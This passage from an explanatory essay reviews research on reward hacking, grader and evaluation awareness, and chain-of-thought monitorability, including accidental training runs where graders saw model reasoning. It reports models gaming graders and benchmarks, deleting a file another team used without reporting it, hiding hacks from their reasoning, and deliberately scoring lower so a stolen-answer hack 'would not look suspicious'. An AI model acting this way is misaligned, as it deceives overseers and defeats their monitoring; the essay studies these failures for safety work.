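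To reduce the motive, developers have to narrow the difference between what the user asks for and what earns the reward. They can fix flawed tests, or they can change the request through inoculation prompting. This method tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer means disobeying. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy, since the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

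### Where models discuss the grader

Researchers have seen models discuss their graders most often in the models' own reasoning. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, 30% to 32% of transcripts from the early and late o3 checkpoints contained a statement that the model was trying to satisfy a grader. The model's final actions targeted a grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy a grader without stating that aim.

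*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of this behaviour. The model receives a direct instruction about which number to output and a hint that an odd number will earn a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The late checkpoint didn't follow the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read, the checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and still followed it.

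The researchers also warned the model that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. The late checkpoint still sometimes disobeyed, in some cases after reasoning that the warning was a bluff because there would be too many responses to review.

The visible output in this test is just a number, which shows that the model disobeyed. Only the reasoning shows that it was trying to earn a reward, and a developer would need to know that to expect similar behaviour elsewhere. This is a reason to keep the reasoning unscored, because penalising talk of graders might well remove the talk and leave the motive, as happened with talk of cheating in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

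A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is aware of a grader, however. Højmark and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned a grader. With Claude Fable 5, steering the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model had apparently been using that representation to earn reward, whether or not it mentioned the grader in its reasoning.

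### How often the newest models cheat

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. The seven models with the lowest reward-hacking rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives more of the figures.

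| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One scenario is 4% of the benchmark, enough that it could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the difference between these three and the bottom two.

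Gray Swan's definition also includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as exploiting a flawed grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Results from earlier in the year were much worse. In June, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

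### Less hacking, or better knowledge of what is checked

The low rates may reflect a real improvement. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to its grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than artificial scenarios. If the graders did become more accurate, the model would also have had less to gain from following clues about them.

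Alternatively, newer models may be better at recognising when someone is checking. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding a short label that made the task look like a test changed those gaps to −9 and −5.

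A model that knows what its examiners look for may also hide a hack by deliberately scoring lower. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers during Anthropic's tests. It submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The most direct evidence on the newest models is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Peralice tested models in an environment that tempts them to take a shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

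| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Both explanations fit part of this table. With the line telling the models that they were in a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated 46 points less than Fable 5.1. Without it, the difference was 23 points, so about half of the apparent improvement depended on the line. The other half could be a real improvement, unless Fable 5.2 had detected the test without being told.

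The line is also ambiguous. A model might cheat less because it expects a grader to penalise cheating, or because the line suggests that the person running the test cares about how it behaves. The same problem led Højmark and colleagues to set the grader against a second party. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

Other results in the same post give reason to be cautious about the lowest rates. On the benchmark peralice's team is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Some of the Fable 5.2 cases that graders had marked as cheating looked like false alarms at first because the model's description of its solution sounded honest, but the numbers in the description differed from those in the code.

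Developers' own audits can miss problems too. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as what later emerged. The company has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

I think the fall in cheating is probably partly real, but the published rates are likely to overstate it. A better test would change what a model believes about the checks without adding a line to the prompt that could reveal the test. Højmark and colleagues do this with fine-tuning. They scanned about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected the planted beliefs were fake, and found one. They are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might recognise the planted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

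## Training runs in which graders saw reasoning by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep their recent models' reasoning away from graders, but later discovered that some graders had received it. These accidents come closer than any laboratory study to showing what happens when leading models are trained this way. They are poor experiments, though, because nobody designed them and most of the affected models have no counterpart trained without the error.

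### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM environments. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

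The 8% is probably an upper limit on the episodes in which reasoning could have changed the reward. Reward code that receives the reasoning but only checks a number or a file would give the same score without it. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, a type of reward model that could respond to its tone or content. Computer-use tasks also closely resemble the web tasks in *Gaming the Judge*, where rewritten reasoning badly misled several judges.

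Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. A separate, earlier error let graders see Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

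Redwood mainly argues that Anthropic should have changed its processes after the first technical error so that the same thing could not happen again. It expects developers to hand more of their work to AI systems, which will make such mistakes more likely just as they become more dangerous. Redwood concedes that protecting the reasoning was not a top priority, because Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning. It also doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. Similarly, Anthropic did not think its errors in developing Mythos Preview posed significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but it considered the standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

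Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must complete a secret side task without being detected. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8%, which suggests that Mythos Preview controls its reasoning slightly better. The grading error is one possible cause, and Mythos Preview's much greater general capability is another. Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error, so if it was one of the previous models near 0%, the error can't be the whole explanation.

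To test for hidden codes, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not storing information in the exact wording. But this test can't detect anything the model left out of its reasoning.

A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between the three affected areas and software engineering. Checking this would be an easy way to learn more from the accident, because both measurements would come from the same model. But the accident might not be the cause of any difference, since models may control their reasoning better in some subjects anyway. The comparison would also understate the damage if the accident had changed how the model reasons outside the affected areas.

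### OpenAI's affected grader

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its own graders had also seen reasoning by mistake. According to Redwood's review of that disclosure, OpenAI had built a system to detect graders that receive reasoning, used it to scan past training runs, and found several affected models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

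OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the mistake had done little harm. First, it compared the grader's verdicts with and without the reasoning. The two versions agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and whose prompts differed slightly. Second, its measure of monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect particular behaviour from what a model writes, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.

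OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its monitorability score had not dropped. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The repeat is the closest either company came to a controlled comparison, but it measured monitorability, not the amount of reward hacking.

Hiding reasoning does prevent persuasion, but there was little to prevent here, because the graders agreed and access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. But GPT-4o's false-positive rate nearly doubled when it judged web agents whose reasoning claimed invented progress. The most likely explanation is that the web agents' reasoning had been rewritten to mislead, while OpenAI's grader read what the policy wrote on its own. Only 1.5% of trajectories were affected, so the policy also had little opportunity to learn to write for that grader. It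 would have had far more if the grader had always read its reasoning.

### Why an undetectable effect could still matter

Redwood regards OpenAI's evidence as moderately strong, because it would have revealed a grader that relied heavily on the reasoning. A weak influence might have gone undetected, since ordinary disagreement between blind graders could hide an effect on 1% of verdicts. A leading model is trained so extensively that even a weak, consistent pressure might change the model (see the opening section).

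Redwood gives an example of what the evidence can't exclude. Suppose the policy's reasoning mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories scored by the affected grader, and the grader marks those trajectories down. During training, the policy might learn to stop mentioning those goals without any change to the rest of its reasoning or to the monitorability score.

Out of a million trajectories, the affected grader would score 15,000, and 15 of those would mention the goals. That is 1.5 in every 100,000 trajectories. Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

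The slip weakens the example but does not undo the broader argument. Redwood separately estimates the largest effect that OpenAI could have missed. It assumes that access to reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's verdicts, and correctly calculates 1% of 1.5% as 1.5 in 10,000. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is only Redwood's guess, that upper limit would amount to 1.5 billion tokens, and the rare-case example to 150 million. Redwood thinks that training scaled down to the upper limit might still exceed the amount used in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. That is less certain for the example, which involves a tenth as much training.

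Dilution slows this kind of learning but doesn't stop it. If the policy mentions its goals equally often in all its trajectories, 98.5% of the mentions are hidden from graders and neither gain nor lose reward. The average penalty is therefore 1.5% of what it would be if every grader penalized the mentions, and the policy would need about 67 times as much training to accumulate the same total penalty. Redwood similarly assumes that the effect scales proportionally, and knows of no strong evidence against this.

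OpenAI tested how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model did, and the measured properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but a habit of occasionally admitting to a worrying goal might respond to training at a very different rate. Redwood would like OpenAI to test something closer to such a habit.

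Even in the bad case, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the model would presumably still work out the plan in its reasoning. But developers would lose the earlier warning they get from stray remarks that reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it. They might then unknowingly release a misaligned model or train its successors on its outputs.

Overall, Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models that the accident would otherwise have caused. If news of the accident had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 10 to 15 on some scale, the evidence would lower it to 11. The 80% is not the probability that the reasoning is undamaged. Redwood also puts the chance that the accident taught the models to leave misaligned goals, or other worrying things, out of their reasoning at perhaps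 3%.

Both numbers are judgements that depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood that the rare-case scenario was unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood writes that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company had cherry-picked it.

### A smaller run with a larger effect

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports a much clearer effect in an existing small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in relative terms. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

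If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while described hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer watching only for talk of hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, and it supports the claim that reasoning stays more candid when no grader scores it. It is also close to the matched comparison that the mathematics experiments lacked. But the results Cheng quotes for the hidden run cover only what the model mentioned, so they don't show whether hiding the reasoning also reduced hacking.

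Google's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. A small run in which the pressure on reasoning is strong enough to change behaviour is weak evidence about a grader used in 1.5% of a much larger run. It does show which direction of change to expect if the influence is large enough.

### How long unscored reasoning will stay informative

Hiding reasoning from graders protects it only from direct pressure. Redwood Research notes that rewarding outputs can also change a model's reasoning, so reasoning that no grader reads may still become less revealing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this effect matters more at Anthropic than the runs in which graders saw reasoning by mistake. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes do their thinking in the output.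 If so, training that makes the output more polished would also make the reasoning more polished.

Some of the other causes lie outside reward. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. It tracked how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can shape the reasoning it does write, which is called controllability. Either ability could make reasoning less useful to a monitor.

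Better pretraining improves the first ability. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, and its usual measure of success is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers cannot avoid improving this unwritten reasoning by being careful with graders.

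Architecture also matters. A looped model passes its working through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more of its thinking without words. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in a family of models called Ouro. More loops made the reasoning less useful to a monitor on three of eight tasks, in logic, science and engineering, and made little difference on the other five. The length of the reasoning didn't explain the change. According to a press report cited by draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, so the design is no longer confined to research models.

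As noted earlier, a model has to write down its plan only for complicated hacks. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, fewer hacks will need a written plan, so the written reasoning will reveal fewer of them even if the model isn't trying to hide them.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could solve far longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it, while meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning helped only a little. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It makes the narrower but still useful claim that if a subject doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many dependent steps. That claim becomes less reliable as models get better at reasoning silently.

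Controllability was low when OpenAI measured it in 13 reasoning models in March 2026, with scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

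If graders see a model's reasoning by mistake, the effects can reach later models even after developers fix the error, because they often fine-tune new models on transcripts from older ones. Redwood Research worries that the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in its development from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

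OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could hide its reasoning, or work without writing it down, may not do so. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

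The trend may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that strengthens the connection between a model's reasoning and its output. It rewards mutual information, which for a given task can be written as

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before seeing the reasoning C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The difference is large when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. In three test models built to have degraded reasoning, the method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models whose reasoning was undamaged.

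This puts training pressure on the reasoning, which developers have been trying to avoid. But unlike a penalty for bad thoughts, it rewards the model for writing what it is about to do. It is less likely to help with Redwood's rare case, because mutual information is an average over responses. A remark that belongs in one response in a thousand adds almost nothing to that average, and a goal that doesn't affect the output adds nothing.

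### Checking what graders receive

Graders at both companies received reasoning that the developers meant to withhold, except perhaps in the case of Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research suggests that this happens because many teams build training environments in parallel, any environment can pass the reasoning to a grader, and nobody is responsible for checking them all. Redwood admits that this is speculation about Anthropic, but it fits an error that affected only three kinds of task.

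Anthropic's other safeguards targeted different faults. Before training, it screened environments for exploitable rewards and for rewards that contradicted the instructions, and fixed many of them. During training, a monitor checked for misbehaviour. In a test on realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to count them as a severe issue. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A grader can receive the reasoning by mistake in an episode that contains no misbehaviour, so a search for hacks can easily miss the mistake.

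Reading the graders' inputs would have worked better. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs would probably have revealed the larger error, provided that the inspector knew to look for reasoning. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. The earlier error affected only 0.01% of episodes, so the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including one, and an inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. That is too many for people to read, so rare faults need an automatic check.

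Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of trajectories and checking whether the reward changes. This works well when the grader is a fixed rule. If one score in 1,000 depends on the reasoning, testing 3,000 altered trajectories gives a 95% chance of detecting it. A judge that scores inconsistently is much harder to test. If its score for the same trajectory changes 3% of the time, distinguishing an extra 0.1% from chance would take roughly 240,000 comparisons.

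Checking whether a grader saw the reasoning would be easier than checking whether the reasoning influenced its grades. A developer could insert a random string into the reasoning and search every grader's input for it. This would reveal a leak even if the grader had ignored the reasoning, but it could miss a leak in which the grader received only a summary.

Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few person-hours of work, and built a fairly reliable check on new environments in a couple of person-weeks. That would have been early enough to protect Mythos Preview. OpenAI's detection system found the fault in OpenAI's runs only after the affected models had finished training. Such a check is most useful before an environment enters training, but it needs to keep running afterwards, because the earlier fault in Opus 4.6 appeared mainly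 near the end of training.
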